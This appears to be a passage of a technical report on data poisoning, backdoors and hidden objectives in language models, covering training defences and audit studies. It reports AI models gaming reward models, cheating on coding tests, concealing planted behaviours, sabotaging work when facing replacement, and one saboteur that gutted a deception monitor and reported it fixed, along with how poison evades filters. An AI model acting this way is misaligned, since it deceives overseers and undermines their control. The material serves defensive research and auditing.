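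A poisoned document in such an attack contains neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour that a filter normally looks for. A reviewer who read the line about Wagner would be right to approve it. The experiments used fine-tuning on small, concentrated datasets, so they do not show whether the same facts would have any effect when scattered through hundreds of billions of tokens. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists it as an open question whether harmless data that passes filters can produce unsafe capabilities in practical settings.

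### Why judging one document at a time is not enough

Suppose a neutral teacher includes the digit 7 in 50% of its number sequences and an owl-loving teacher includes it in 52%. A single sequence is almost no evidence of which teacher wrote it. But in 10,000 sequences, the owl-loving teacher would be expected to include a 7 in 200 more, which is four standard deviations above the neutral teacher's average and very unlikely to be chance. The difference is detectable only across the dataset as a whole, so a filter that scores each document separately would miss it, however good the scoring.

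Something close to this happens in real models. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in a set of clean sequences with one drawn at random, matching the biased teacher only in how often each number appeared. In small Pythia models, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained. In OLMo, another family of open models, 5% to 36% remained, so more of the signal there lay in the order of the numbers or their relation to the prompt.

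An attacker may be able to give a model a trait without writing any training data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) examines datasets used to teach a model which of two answers people prefer. Selecting the pairs that a model with a certain trait would favour is enough to pass that trait to a student, even one built on a different model. The pairs are genuine and unaltered, so the bias lies only in which ones were selected.

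In some kinds of training, the signal never appears in text. A student can learn from a teacher's probabilities for each next token while training on passages the student wrote itself. Tang and colleagues found that animal preferences passed between different models in 26 of 30 such pairings, even though they had screened the passages for any mention of the animal. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) showed that a trait can also pass through the scores a judge model gives a student's answers, but they did not detect transfer when they built the judge on a different model.

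Developers can test whole datasets instead, but in the example of the digit 7, no particular sequence is poisoned, so they can only accept or reject the entire dataset. The test also requires a clean dataset for comparison, ideally from a version of the teacher without the trait. A developer who suspects the teacher has the trait does not have that version. A reliable record of which model wrote or scored the data, and of who selected it, may be more useful here than any inspection of the contents.

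Egan and colleagues look for an unknown trait without a clean reference. They fine-tune the same base model separately on several datasets from one teacher and record how the weights change. A trait should move the weights in much the same direction every time, while the skills needed for coding or arithmetic vary from dataset to dataset. If Δ̄ is the average change and S is the matrix that describes how the changes vary around it, they estimate the trait's direction as S⁻¹Δ̄, which favours directions that are consistent across datasets. In tests with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, this recovered animal preferences without any information about which animal to look for, and removing the direction suppressed the preference with almost no loss of skill. The method requires a separate training run for each dataset. It also returns a direction whether or not a trait exists, so someone still has to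 amplify that direction in the model and see whether its behaviour changes.

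## Training methods that limit what poisoned data can teach

Even a good filter lets some poisoned documents through, about 13 of 250 in the earlier example. Several training methods assume this will happen and try to limit what the model learns from the poison that remains in the data.

### Anti-backdoor learning

*Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) presents an early method of this kind, for image classifiers. The researchers poisoned 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images with each of nine attacks and tracked the loss, which measures how far a network's predictions are from the labels. For every attack, the loss fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones, and for six attacks the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two passes through the data. Poisoned images are easier to learn because they carry a mark that always comes with the same label, which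 is simpler to recognise than, for example, the shape of a bird. The network also learned the strongest attacks fastest, so an attacker who slows the learning to avoid detection tends to get a weaker backdoor.

Their defence has two stages. Let ℓ be the loss on one image and γ a threshold, which they set at 0.5. For the first 20 of 100 passes, training minimises

average over all images of sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ

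While an image's loss is above γ, this is ordinary training. Once the loss drops below γ, the sign flips and training pushes it back up. Clean images therefore hover around the threshold, while the network learns the poisoned ones too quickly for the push to hold them there. The developer then isolates the 1% of images with the lowest loss, and for the remaining passes training minimises

average of ℓ over the other images − average of ℓ over the isolated images

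The minus sign makes the network unlearn the isolated images through gradient ascent. The network gets worse at giving these images their labels, which breaks the link between the mark and the label. Nine-tenths of the poisoned images are still among the rest of the data, but they all contain the same link, so unlearning a small sample is enough.

Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the method reduced the average attack success rate from 97.7% to 7.7%, though the most resistant attack still succeeded 29.8% of the time. Accuracy on clean images was 84.8%, slightly better than the 83.6% of undefended networks. When the training data contained no poison, the method lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.6 on a subset of ImageNet, a larger image collection.

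### Why low loss is a poor guide to poison in web text

All of this depends on being able to identify poisoned data early in training by its low loss, which is doubtful for a language model trained on the web.

The image network was trained on each picture 20 times before the isolation step. A language model is usually trained on each document about once, so a document's loss is recorded before the model has trained on it. The backdoor can lower that loss only if the model has already learned the pattern from other poisoned documents, and by then the backdoor is partly in place. The developer could recompute the loss on every document with a later checkpoint, but this takes roughly a third as much computation as training on them.

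Plenty of harmless text, such as software licences, cookie notices and copied menus, also has low loss. The lowest 1% of 260 million documents is 2.6 million, and even if all 250 poisoned documents were among them, they would make up only about one in 10,000. Unlearning that set would mostly make the model worse at predicting this harmless text. In the image experiments, by contrast, there were ten times as many poisoned images as places in the isolated set.

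Some poisoned data would not have low loss. The gibberish in Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents is hard to predict even for a model that has learned the backdoor, so a defence that looks for poison among the lowest-loss examples would probably miss those documents.

Models do not always learn unwanted behaviour before the intended task. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects too. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tracked this through fine-tuning runs of 40 steps. In the seven runs where broad misbehaviour appeared, the models had learned 93% of the coding task, on average, before it did. Stopping early would have avoided the misbehaviour, but the researchers could tell when to stop only because they had a test that showed when it began. Hu and colleagues' command backdoor also appeared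 late.

Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025) noted in *Pots* that researchers had studied loss-based isolation only in traditional deep learning models, not in large language models. There still appears to be no version of the method for pretraining on web text.

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes the most closely related recent method, which works during fine-tuning. The developer adds examples of a second, harmless backdoor to the untrusted data, fine-tunes on the mixture, then fine-tunes again to make the model respond safely to the dummy trigger. If both backdoors rely on the same mechanism inside the network, disabling the known one should disable the unknown one. The developer doesn't need to find the poisoned examples or know the real trigger. But the method might not help against a behaviour that shares too little with the dummy, such as a loyalty with no trigger.

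### Asking for the unwanted behaviour during training

In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to the training examples, then leaves it out when people use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan, Woodruff and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When every example included the system prompt (standing instructions at the start of a conversation) "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered other questions in English, but often still in capitals.

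The likely reason is that a model learns less from text it already predicts well. If the model gives the next token in an example a probability p, training raises that token's score by an amount proportional to 1 − p. If the instruction raises p from 0.1 to 0.9, that amount becomes nine times smaller, so training does much less to make the model speak Spanish in general.

Tan and colleagues also tried this against a backdoor. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code with a trigger made of symbols and 6,000 examples of secure code without it. The model misbehaved broadly when the trigger was present. The backdoor lost most of its effect when the training prompt said that the assistant was evil only if the user's message contained "an unusual token". A vaguer prompt, which mentioned only unusual behaviour in response to an unusual token, also worked. A developer can use this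 version without knowing the trigger, the behaviour or which examples are poisoned. Prompts that did not mention a trigger were much less effective.

This is one of the more promising results for unknown poison, but the test conditions were favourable. Half the examples contained the trigger, which was an unusual token. Tan and colleagues found that prompts work better the more accurately they describe the backdoor, so a prompt about unusual tokens would probably work less well against a trigger like "blue heron". Web pages also have no system prompt, and a pretrained model that has not yet learned to follow instructions responds only weakly to one.

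Inoculation prompting seems to reduce a model's abilities only slightly. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested it in four settings and found less of the unwanted behaviour without a substantial loss of the desired skills. Prompts that drew out the behaviour more strongly before fine-tuning also protected better against it, so developers can use this to choose between prompts. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, cite a study in which the method reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90% in production reinforcement learning, where the misalignment came from models gaming their tests.

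However, inoculation can replace one backdoor with another. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on the 90 harmless facts about Hitler described earlier, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. The trigger was a distinctive answer format, and uninoculated models given that format called themselves Hitler 31% of the time. The researchers then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". With no system prompt, seven of the ten gave Hitler as their name in at most 1% of answers. When the training instruction was restored, the rate was close to 100% in the nine models where inoculation had worked. Some of them also adopted the persona when told "When roleplaying, be funny!" or even "Never adopt any unexpected characters". When the researchers trained with a different instruction, the persona returned only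 under prompts very close to that instruction, so the range of prompts that trigger the persona depends heavily on the instruction's wording.

Dubiński and colleagues also tested whether enough clean data would cancel the effect of the bad data, and found that it mostly hid the problem from the usual test. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to standard questions were misaligned. But when a system prompt told the model to format its answers as a Python string, which resembles the coding examples, the rate was 22.3% with only 20% insecure code.

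### Reducing the leaks

Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (*Don't Inoculate Everything*, 2026) reduced these leaks by keeping some examples out of the inoculation. They took a clean 5% of the training set, repeated it until it filled 25% of training, and paired it with varied ordinary prompts, including direct negations of the inoculation prompt. The other examples kept the inoculation prompt. In six set-ups, with models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, the unwanted behaviour leaked less than after standard inoculation, and on average the models kept more of the desired behaviour. The models could still misbehave when explicitly asked to.

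Leakage rose substantially when tainted examples got into the clean subset, while inoculating clean examples by mistake had comparatively little effect. A developer should therefore accept an example as clean only when fairly sure that it is. Poison that looks clean is difficult to handle, as it is for filters, because with this method it would end up among the examples that training repeats most.

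O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to prepare the model earlier, between pretraining and post-training. They invented a token that stands for a kind of quarantine and trained a 120-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens of documents in which AI systems misbehave only inside that quarantine. Then they fine-tuned the model on dangerous medical, financial and sports advice, with the token in the system prompt. Without the token, the model gave harmful advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a comparable model not trained on the documents. On six broader tests of misbehaviour, the rates were 17% and 41%.

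Documents about rogue or misused AI systems also helped, although they did not focus on risky advice, so a developer may only need to name a broad class of behaviour. But ordinary inoculation prompting suppressed the harmful advice better and did about as well on the broader tests. The benefit was also unreliable in 30-billion- and 550-billion-parameter models from the same family, and prompts that resembled the fine-tuning prompts brought back some of the misbehaviour.

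### Supplying the trait inside the network

A prompt can inoculate only against behaviour it can draw out. Preventative steering avoids wording the request at training time by adding the trait to the model's activations directly. Riché and colleagues, who tested it alongside other methods, credit it to a 2025 paper by Runjin Chen and others. The developer writes pairs of opposite instructions, one asking for the trait and one against it, and collects the model's answers to each. The difference between the average activations in the two sets is a vector v that points towards the trait. During fine-tuning, each activation h at a chosen layer becomes

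h + αv

where α sets the strength. The developer removes the vector afterwards. As a simple picture, suppose the training data call for a shift of size s in the direction of v. With αv already supplied, the weights need to learn only the difference, s − α. If α is close to s, they learn almost none of the trait, and if it is too large they may learn its opposite.

An inoculation adapter does the same job with a small set of extra weights. The developer trains the adapter only on examples of the unwanted trait, freezes it, and attaches it while training a second adapter on the real task. Only the second adapter stays in the finished model. Inoculation adapters trained on a different collection of text worked about as well as closely matched ones, so the examples of the trait don't have to resemble the contaminated data.

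Riché and colleagues compared these methods in nine set-ups across five model families. Prompting and steering were the best existing methods. The adapters did somewhat better on average, but the margins of error were too wide to say by how much. Methods that suppressed the unwanted trait more strongly usually also lost more of the desired one. The plain adapter, for example, suppressed the unwanted trait strongly but kept less of the desired one than prompting or steering did.

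Adapters had a clearer advantage when a prompt could not draw out the trait. In one set-up, the training answers were in French, written in a cipher the model did not know. Inoculation prompting failed to stop the model from learning the cipher, while the adapter versions learned French without reliably learning the cipher. Steering worked in two of three hard cases of this sort, and the adapters worked in all three. The researchers also checked the plain adapter for new surprise triggers in three set-ups and found none. A further automated search found none either, but they consider that only weak evidence.

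The same comparison included a method for which the developer need not describe the trait at all. It adds a penalty whenever the fine-tuned model's answers to ordinary requests drift away from the original model's:

loss = loss on the task + λ · KL(new model ‖ original model)

KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The KL penalty did worst overall, even when the researchers chose the best of three values of λ for each set-up. It holds back general changes whether or not the developer wants them. It also could not be expected to catch a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the ordinary requests.

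### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Gradient routing lets the model learn unwanted material but directs it to weights that the developer can delete. There is a precedent in work on backdoors. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) lists a defence called Trap and Replace, which tries to trap a backdoor in a part of the network that is easy to replace.

In the version by Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, the developer reserves a small share of the weights in each layer and treats documents according to their labels:

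- Documents labelled as unwanted update only the reserved weights.
- Documents labelled as wanted pass through the network with the reserved weights set to zero, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
- Unlabelled documents train the whole network as usual.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero for good.

The main advantage over filtering is that the model retains less from unwanted documents that the labels miss. Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on simple stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted material, and left 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After they deleted the weights reserved for Spanish, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model that had read 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. Because the reserved weights already handled Spanish,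 they also absorbed most of the effect of the unlabelled text. If a filter had missed the same amount, the model would have kept everything it learned from that text. Leakage into the remaining weights also shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

In a more realistic test, they removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. At any given level of general ability, the routed model had less biology knowledge than models trained on filtered data. It needed about 5% to 6% more computation to reach the same general performance. Restoring the biology knowledge took 92 million tokens of biology text, the same as after strict filtering. After a leading method that removes knowledge from a finished model, restoring it took only 13 million.

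Later work extends the idea in two directions. The models in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) have a core for general knowledge and several removable modules, so a developer can offer different capabilities to different users from a single training run. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) attempts the harder job of moving biology knowledge that a pretrained model already has into removable parts. After deletion, the model still scored 64.3% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge where guessing would give 25%, compared with 68.4% when gradient masking was used alone. These scores come before a final clean-up step, but they show why it helps to start routing during pretraining, since masking keeps new material out of the ordinary weights without removing what is already there.

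Routing is difficult to use against backdoors because someone has to label the poison. The reserved weights absorbed unlabelled Spanish because labelled Spanish had already trained them. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) analyses an ideal case, in which one known example trains one set of weights and all the other examples train the rest, so deleting the first set removes that example's direct influence. A developer facing unknown poison doesn't know which examples to separate. If everything the earlier filter flagged were routed to reserved weights, those weights might also absorb the 13 poisoned documents it missed. But the far more numerous harmless documents it flagged could just as easily determine what those weights specialise in. The experiments here removed languages and subjects, so they do not show whether routing can confine a triggered behaviour.

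### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the developer searches for inputs that make the model misbehave and trains it to respond correctly to them. If A is the set of changes to an input that the developer can try, training looks for weights θ that minimise

average over examples x of max over a in A of ℓ(θ, x changed by a)

This can stop a weakness from reaching users if it is done before release. But it is reliable against a backdoor only if A includes the trigger or something the model treats as similar.

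Some triggers are easy to cover in testing. If the trigger is a date in the next ten years, about 3,650 prompts cover every possibility. Phrases are far harder, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 billion two-token phrases, and a developer testing a million a day would need about 27 years to try them all. A guided search can be much faster, but it needs some signal that it is getting closer to the trigger, and a backdoor that activates only when the whole trigger is present gives very little. The developer also has to recognise the misbehaviour. If a test prompt contained "blue heron", an automatic grader might pass the resulting reply, which would be polite and contain an address.

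Training on a limited set of prompts can also protect against similar ones. Dymkiewicz and colleagues found that their method reduced leakage even on types of prompt left out of training. This helps when a behaviour spreads to similar wording, but an attacker can choose a trigger unlike anything the developer would try. Adversarial training may then improve the model's behaviour on every tested input while leaving the backdoor intact, as happened in Anthropic's sleeper agents study.

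### Which methods need the behaviour named

What the developer has to know in advance varies a good deal.

| Method | Must the developer name the behaviour? | What else it needs | Where researchers have tried it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoculation prompting | Usually, though a vague description of a backdoor worked in one test | A prompt that draws the behaviour out | Fine-tuning and production reinforcement learning |
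| Preventative steering and inoculation adapters | Yes | Opposite instructions, or examples of the trait | Fine-tuning, with models of up to 70 billion parameters |
| Gradient routing | Yes, as a subject or type of text | Labels for much of the unwanted data | Pretraining, with 254 million parameters in Shilov and colleagues' largest test |
| Adversarial training | Yes, well enough to recognise it | Inputs that contain the trigger or something close to it | Post-training |
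| Penalty for drifting from the original model | No | Ordinary requests and a trusted original | Fine-tuning |
| Anti-backdoor learning | No | Plenty of poison, which the model learns early | Image classifiers |
| Dummy backdoor | No, but the developer chooses a stand-in | A mechanism that both backdoors share | Fine-tuning |

Differentially private training and partitioned training also work without developers having to specify which behaviour they want to prevent, because these methods limit the influence of any small group of examples, whatever those examples teach.

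The methods with the best results on language models mostly need a description of the unwanted behaviour. They suit a developer who knows what is wrong with the data, for example that the coding examples reward cheating. They help less against an attacker, because the developer has to guess which behaviour the attacker chose. A vague guess may be enough for a backdoor with an odd trigger, as Tan and colleagues found, but a secret loyalty would be harder to prevent. A developer could ask the model during training to favour some company or politician. If the developer doesn't know whom the loyalty serves, though, this request would probably draw out that particular loyalty only weakly, and a prompt that draws out a behaviour weakly gives weak protection against learning it.

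## Auditing a finished model by investigation

Unlike a developer choosing a training method, an auditor of the finished model can revise a guess about the hidden behaviour after every answer.

### An audit as a search

In the earlier example, the ministry's model favours one company on mining licences. An auditor who doesn't know this might ask for a range of briefings and notice that two of them praise the same firm, which is enough to form a hypothesis. The auditor then tries to elicit the behaviour, for example by requesting the same briefing many times with the firms' names exchanged. If the praise follows the name instead of the firm's record, the hypothesis looks stronger. With white-box access, the auditor can also examine which activations accompany the name. Finally, the auditor gives the same prompts to a clean control, a comparable model without the suspected behaviour, such as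 an earlier checkpoint. Without a control, the auditor can't tell a planted loyalty from a preference that any model might pick up from the business press.

Eliciting the behaviour is often the hardest part. If it appears in response to a share p of the prompts that the auditor might try, then n independent prompts produce it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a behaviour appears in response to 1% of prompts, an auditor needs about 300 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If it appears in response to 0.1%, the auditor needs about 3,000. A behaviour triggered by a specific phrase, such as "blue heron", appears far too rarely for this approach, so researchers have built separate scanners for triggers. Investigation works better on behaviours that appear across a class of situations, provided the auditor tries that class and recognises the behaviour.

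### Ways to question a model

The simplest tool is an interview, in which the auditor talks to the model, changes its standing instructions and follows up on odd answers. But a model may have learned not to reveal a hidden behaviour, so auditors also use methods that take it out of its usual role.

In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer and lets the model continue. If the answer begins "I should remember not to mention", the model may well go on to name the secret. The auditor can also have the model write the user's next message, because training a model to keep a secret usually covers only the assistant's replies. In text completion, the auditor asks the model to continue a passage of plain text outside any conversation.

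Automated agents can run many such conversations. Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, expands a short description of a scenario into a conversation of many turns, in which the model under test may have simulated tools. It then scores the transcript for worrying behaviour. This gives an auditor thousands of conversations, but someone still has to write descriptions that cover the right situations.

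### Reading the activations

One white-box tool, the sparse autoencoder, approximates each activation h as a sum of directions:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₖdₖ

Here b is a constant, each dᵢ is a fixed direction, and fᵢ measures how strongly that direction is present. The autoencoder's training pushes most of the fᵢ to zero on any input, which makes the remaining directions easier to interpret. Researchers call these directions features and label each one by reading the texts that activate it most. When the model gives an odd answer, an auditor can check the active features for suspicious labels.

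An auditor can steer the finished model by adding a vector to its activations while it answers, whereas preventative steering adds one during training. A vector pointing from dishonest answers towards honest ones might bring out something otherwise hidden. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer plain-language questions about activations. The logit lens is a cruder tool that shows which words the network would produce if it ended at an intermediate layer.

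### The case for deeper access

Developers have often given outside auditors only black-box access. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that this is too little. A black-box test can reveal a fault by producing an example of it, but without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee that a fault is absent. Developers who know the tests can also adjust a model's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem.

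White-box access helps partly because an auditor can calculate which changes to an input or to the activations would push the model towards a particular output. It can also provide evidence that a model lacks a behaviour. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter its users' political views. If no classifier could distinguish conservative users from liberal ones using the model's internal representations, this would be better evidence against such flattery than any number of balanced answers.

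Casper and colleagues also argue for what they call outside-the-box access, which covers the training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. These help an auditor decide where to look and trace a fault to its cause. Developers worry that such access could leak trade secrets or the model itself. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could run white-box tools through an interface that never releases the weights, or work in secure rooms at the developer's offices, much as nuclear inspectors work on site. They acknowledge that nobody has yet designed an interface that is comprehensive, flexible and secure.

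Their argument shows that an auditor with more access can do more. Experiments are needed to measure how much this improves the audit's results, and in those run so far, access to training data has helped more than access to activations.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a blind test led by Samuel Marks. The researchers first taught a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that reward models, which score answers during training in imitation of human judgement, have 52 biases. One invented bias was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even for omelettes. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases and found that it also exploited the other five, so it had learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models. They also trained it never to admit to having this objective.

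Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it. Their access to the model and its data differed. After a period of open-ended work, the organisers told them one of the 52 unusual behaviours and asked them to explain its cause and list any others with the same cause. Three teams succeeded, and the team that failed was the only one without access to the training data.

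The three successful teams all found the small part of the data that described the biases. The fastest did so after 90 minutes of work by one researcher, who gave the model a prompt about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and browsed the active features of a sparse autoencoder. When the researchers put the same phrase into a search engine that ranks training documents by meaning, they found the crucial documents equally well, so the result was weaker evidence for white-box tools than it first seemed.

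The autoencoder was more useful than a search of the training data when the auditor had only a symptom to work from, such as the model adding chocolate to an omelette recipe. Searching the data for such a recipe found more recipes, but some of the features active while the model wrote one were about reward-model biases. By switching these features on and off, the researchers could show that they caused the model to add the chocolate.

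With only four teams, the test can't show how much each kind of access contributed. Anthropic also warns that real training data may not contain a handful of documents that explain everything. The successful teams were in effect doing an outside-the-box audit, which someone who has only downloaded the weights can't do.

### AuditBench

Human teams are expensive, and they can't repeat a blind test once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced them with an AI agent. It investigated 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these behaviours appear in nearly every conversation, such as flattering the user. Others need a particular context, such as giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, or slightly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

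The researchers made four models for each behaviour by combining two ways of planting it with two ways of teaching the model to conceal it. The first way of planting it was to train the model on 3,000 conversations in which the assistant behaved that way, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The second was to train it on 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which the model had shown the behaviour. To teach concealment, they fine-tuned the model on evasive answers, either alone or with its earlier confessions as examples of what to avoid.

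Concealment training was necessary because some models revealed their hidden behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues report that, without it, models trained on documents confessed in response to about 51% of test prompts, and models trained on conversations to about 9%. The stronger concealment method reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In each run it could write up to 25,000 tokens, and then had to reduce its findings to ten guesses. A run counted as a success if another model judged that any of the ten matched the planted behaviour. The investigator made 16 runs on each of the 56 models with each of 13 sets of tools, or 11,648 in all. It could always chat with the model it was investigating, and most sets gave it one additional tool.

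| Additional tool | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (chat only) | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, writing the user's turn, or text completion | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Writing the user's turn, with a helper model | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Petri transcripts | Black-box | 30.9% |
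| Steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

The helper model wrote a varied set of prompts, ran them all and returned the results to the investigator. This made a big difference, even though the investigator could have used the same basic methods without help.

The 58.0% success rate is an average over groups with very different results. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded on 86.6% of runs against models trained on documents with the weaker concealment, and on 82.6% with the stronger. Since the four groups are the same size, the rate for models trained on conversations must have been only about 31%. Text completion probably works so well on the models trained on documents because they learned from passages describing their own behaviour and will write similar passages. An attacker could avoid leaving this clue by training the model on examples of the behaviour without descriptions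 of it.

White-box tools helped mainly on the easier targets. On models trained on documents with the weaker concealment, the average success rate across five tools was 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models trained on conversations with the same concealment, the tools changed the average by less than a percentage point, and on both groups with the stronger concealment, they lowered it by three to four points. On the hardest group, models trained on conversations with the stronger concealment, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

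These figures are not the detection rates an auditor needs. Every target had a planted behaviour and the investigator knew to look for one, so the benchmark could not measure how often the investigator would accuse a clean model. A real auditor with ten suspicions would also have to work out which was right. On the other hand, a stronger investigator with more time might find considerably more.

### Why a good tool may not help

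Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could bring up the right evidence without helping the investigator reach the right answer. They call this the tool-to-agent gap.

The investigator often did not use its tool enough. In two-thirds of the runs where it had plain text completion, it never called the tool. Working alone, it succeeded only about 15% of the time on behaviours that text completion reliably exposed when a helper model ran it. It also wasted prefilling by supplying opening words that the audited model would probably have written anyway.

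Other tools distracted the investigator. Steering towards honesty made models confess to faults they did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads. Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern sabotage, which few of the planted behaviours resembled. Investigators who read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those without them, and did better on some behaviours but worse on others: they identified models that agree with users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone, but those with a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60.

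An investigator also has to draw the right hypothesis from the evidence. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that only produced the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. In a more successful case, features related to AI regulation led the investigator to ask about particular laws. It identified a bias against such regulation in eight of 16 runs, compared with one using chat alone. Activation oracles, which also need white-box access, raised this to 14, and prefilling with a helper model, which does not, raised it to 15.

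A developer choosing audit tools should therefore test each tool together with whoever will use it. The choice of test models also affects the results. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) audited 163 models with planted biases in medical reasoning, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients. All three of their white-box tools helped the auditing agent identify biases about race, but steering made it worse at identifying biases about age. Black-box audits worked best on models whose written reasoning mentioned the bias.

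Wang and colleagues also found that planting a behaviour can damage a model in ways that affect the audit. Models with the race bias revealed more about it if they had kept more of their medical accuracy, while models with the gender bias revealed less if they had kept more of their conversational quality. These are correlations, but they make it risky to assume that a tool that works on one collection of test models will also work on a real model.

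### Catching an overt saboteur

The benchmark had no clean models, but in January 2026 researchers at Anthropic included two in a test of the company's own pre-release audit (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, 2026). They also trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, mostly while behaving normally elsewhere. When one of the saboteurs had to repair a crashing program that watched other models for deception, it emptied the program's lists of warning signs and reported that the program was fixed.

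Anthropic's version of Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from some 700 scenarios. A researcher who normally does this job in the company's audits then had two hours to classify the five models, and got all of them right. Guessing by coin toss would get all five right one time in 32. The researcher put the chance that a model was trying to harm the company above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the two benign models.

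Working alone, the agent exposed only one of the three. It had flagged sabotage by the other two in individual transcripts, but lost this evidence when it averaged scores and summarised thousands of conversations. The researcher found the other two by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. An audit can therefore elicit and record a behaviour but leave it out of the final report.

The choice of control also mattered. Both benign models misbehaved more than the public version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the auditor had used that version as the control, the saboteurs' scores alone would have exposed them, but the benign models would have looked suspicious too.

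"Overt" means that nobody had trained these models to hide their sabotage from an audit. Two of them had learned from examples that were meant to be subtle, but all three sometimes did things that no honest mistake could explain. The test therefore says little about three harder cases:

- A model might do slightly worse work than it could, with errors that look accidental. An auditor would have to compare average performance over many tasks, and Treutlein and colleagues had not seen their agents do this effectively.
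- It might have learned to conceal its aims, as the AuditBench models had.
- It might behave well whenever it detects a test, or sabotage work only when certain that the situation is real.

The saboteurs also misbehaved in some coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which made them easier to catch. A secretly loyal model that misbehaves only to serve its principal could give an auditor far fewer chances to catch it.

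### Looking for behaviour that nobody planted

An audit of a real model may find something odd that the auditor then has to interpret without the known answer that a test model provides. Google DeepMind built Gram, an extension of Petri, to look for sabotage by coding and research agents. In *Gram*, Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar (2026) tested Gemini models in 17 simulated scenarios that gave them a reason to sabotage, and the models misbehaved in about 2–3% of runs. An accompanying post, *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, reports that the rate rose to as much as 8% when the auditing agent tried to provoke them.

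Gram's most useful addition is an investigator agent that edits a scenario and runs it again to find what caused the behaviour. In one scenario, a model summarised a budget that recommended replacing the model, and it sabotaged the work in 6.2% of runs. When the agent removed a sentence about wiping the model's weights, the rate fell to 0.2%. Lindner and colleagues attribute many of the failures to overeagerness, meaning the models played a part too readily or pursued a goal too hard. More realistic settings with fewer nudges brought the rates close to zero.

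The failures matter even if they depend on the wording. In a reply under the post, one of the researchers argued that a model that misbehaves in response to certain phrases is in effect misaligned, because people will not avoid every such phrase. An attacker who plants a backdoor relies on much the same sensitivity to particular phrases.

In a companion study, Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues gave Gemini models coding tasks in Google's real alignment research code, where a badly motivated model could have weakened a safeguard. One task was to review changes that included an upgrade to a system for detecting scheming. The models did not scheme unprompted, but they sometimes did when the researchers gave them a hidden goal, or encouraged them to think about their own situation and pursue goals. These prompted runs are a positive control, showing that the tasks can reveal scheming when it is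 present.

In a similar audit by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four leading models as coding assistants in a simulated AI laboratory. Their paper, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, reports no confirmed sabotage of safety research. It is less clear whether the models believed the setting was real. According to a comment under the Gemini post, AISI found a higher rate of test awareness when it showed a model two transcripts and asked which was the test. The Gemini researchers replied that this gives an upper limit, since a test is easier to spot beside a real example than alone.

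### Audits after real incidents

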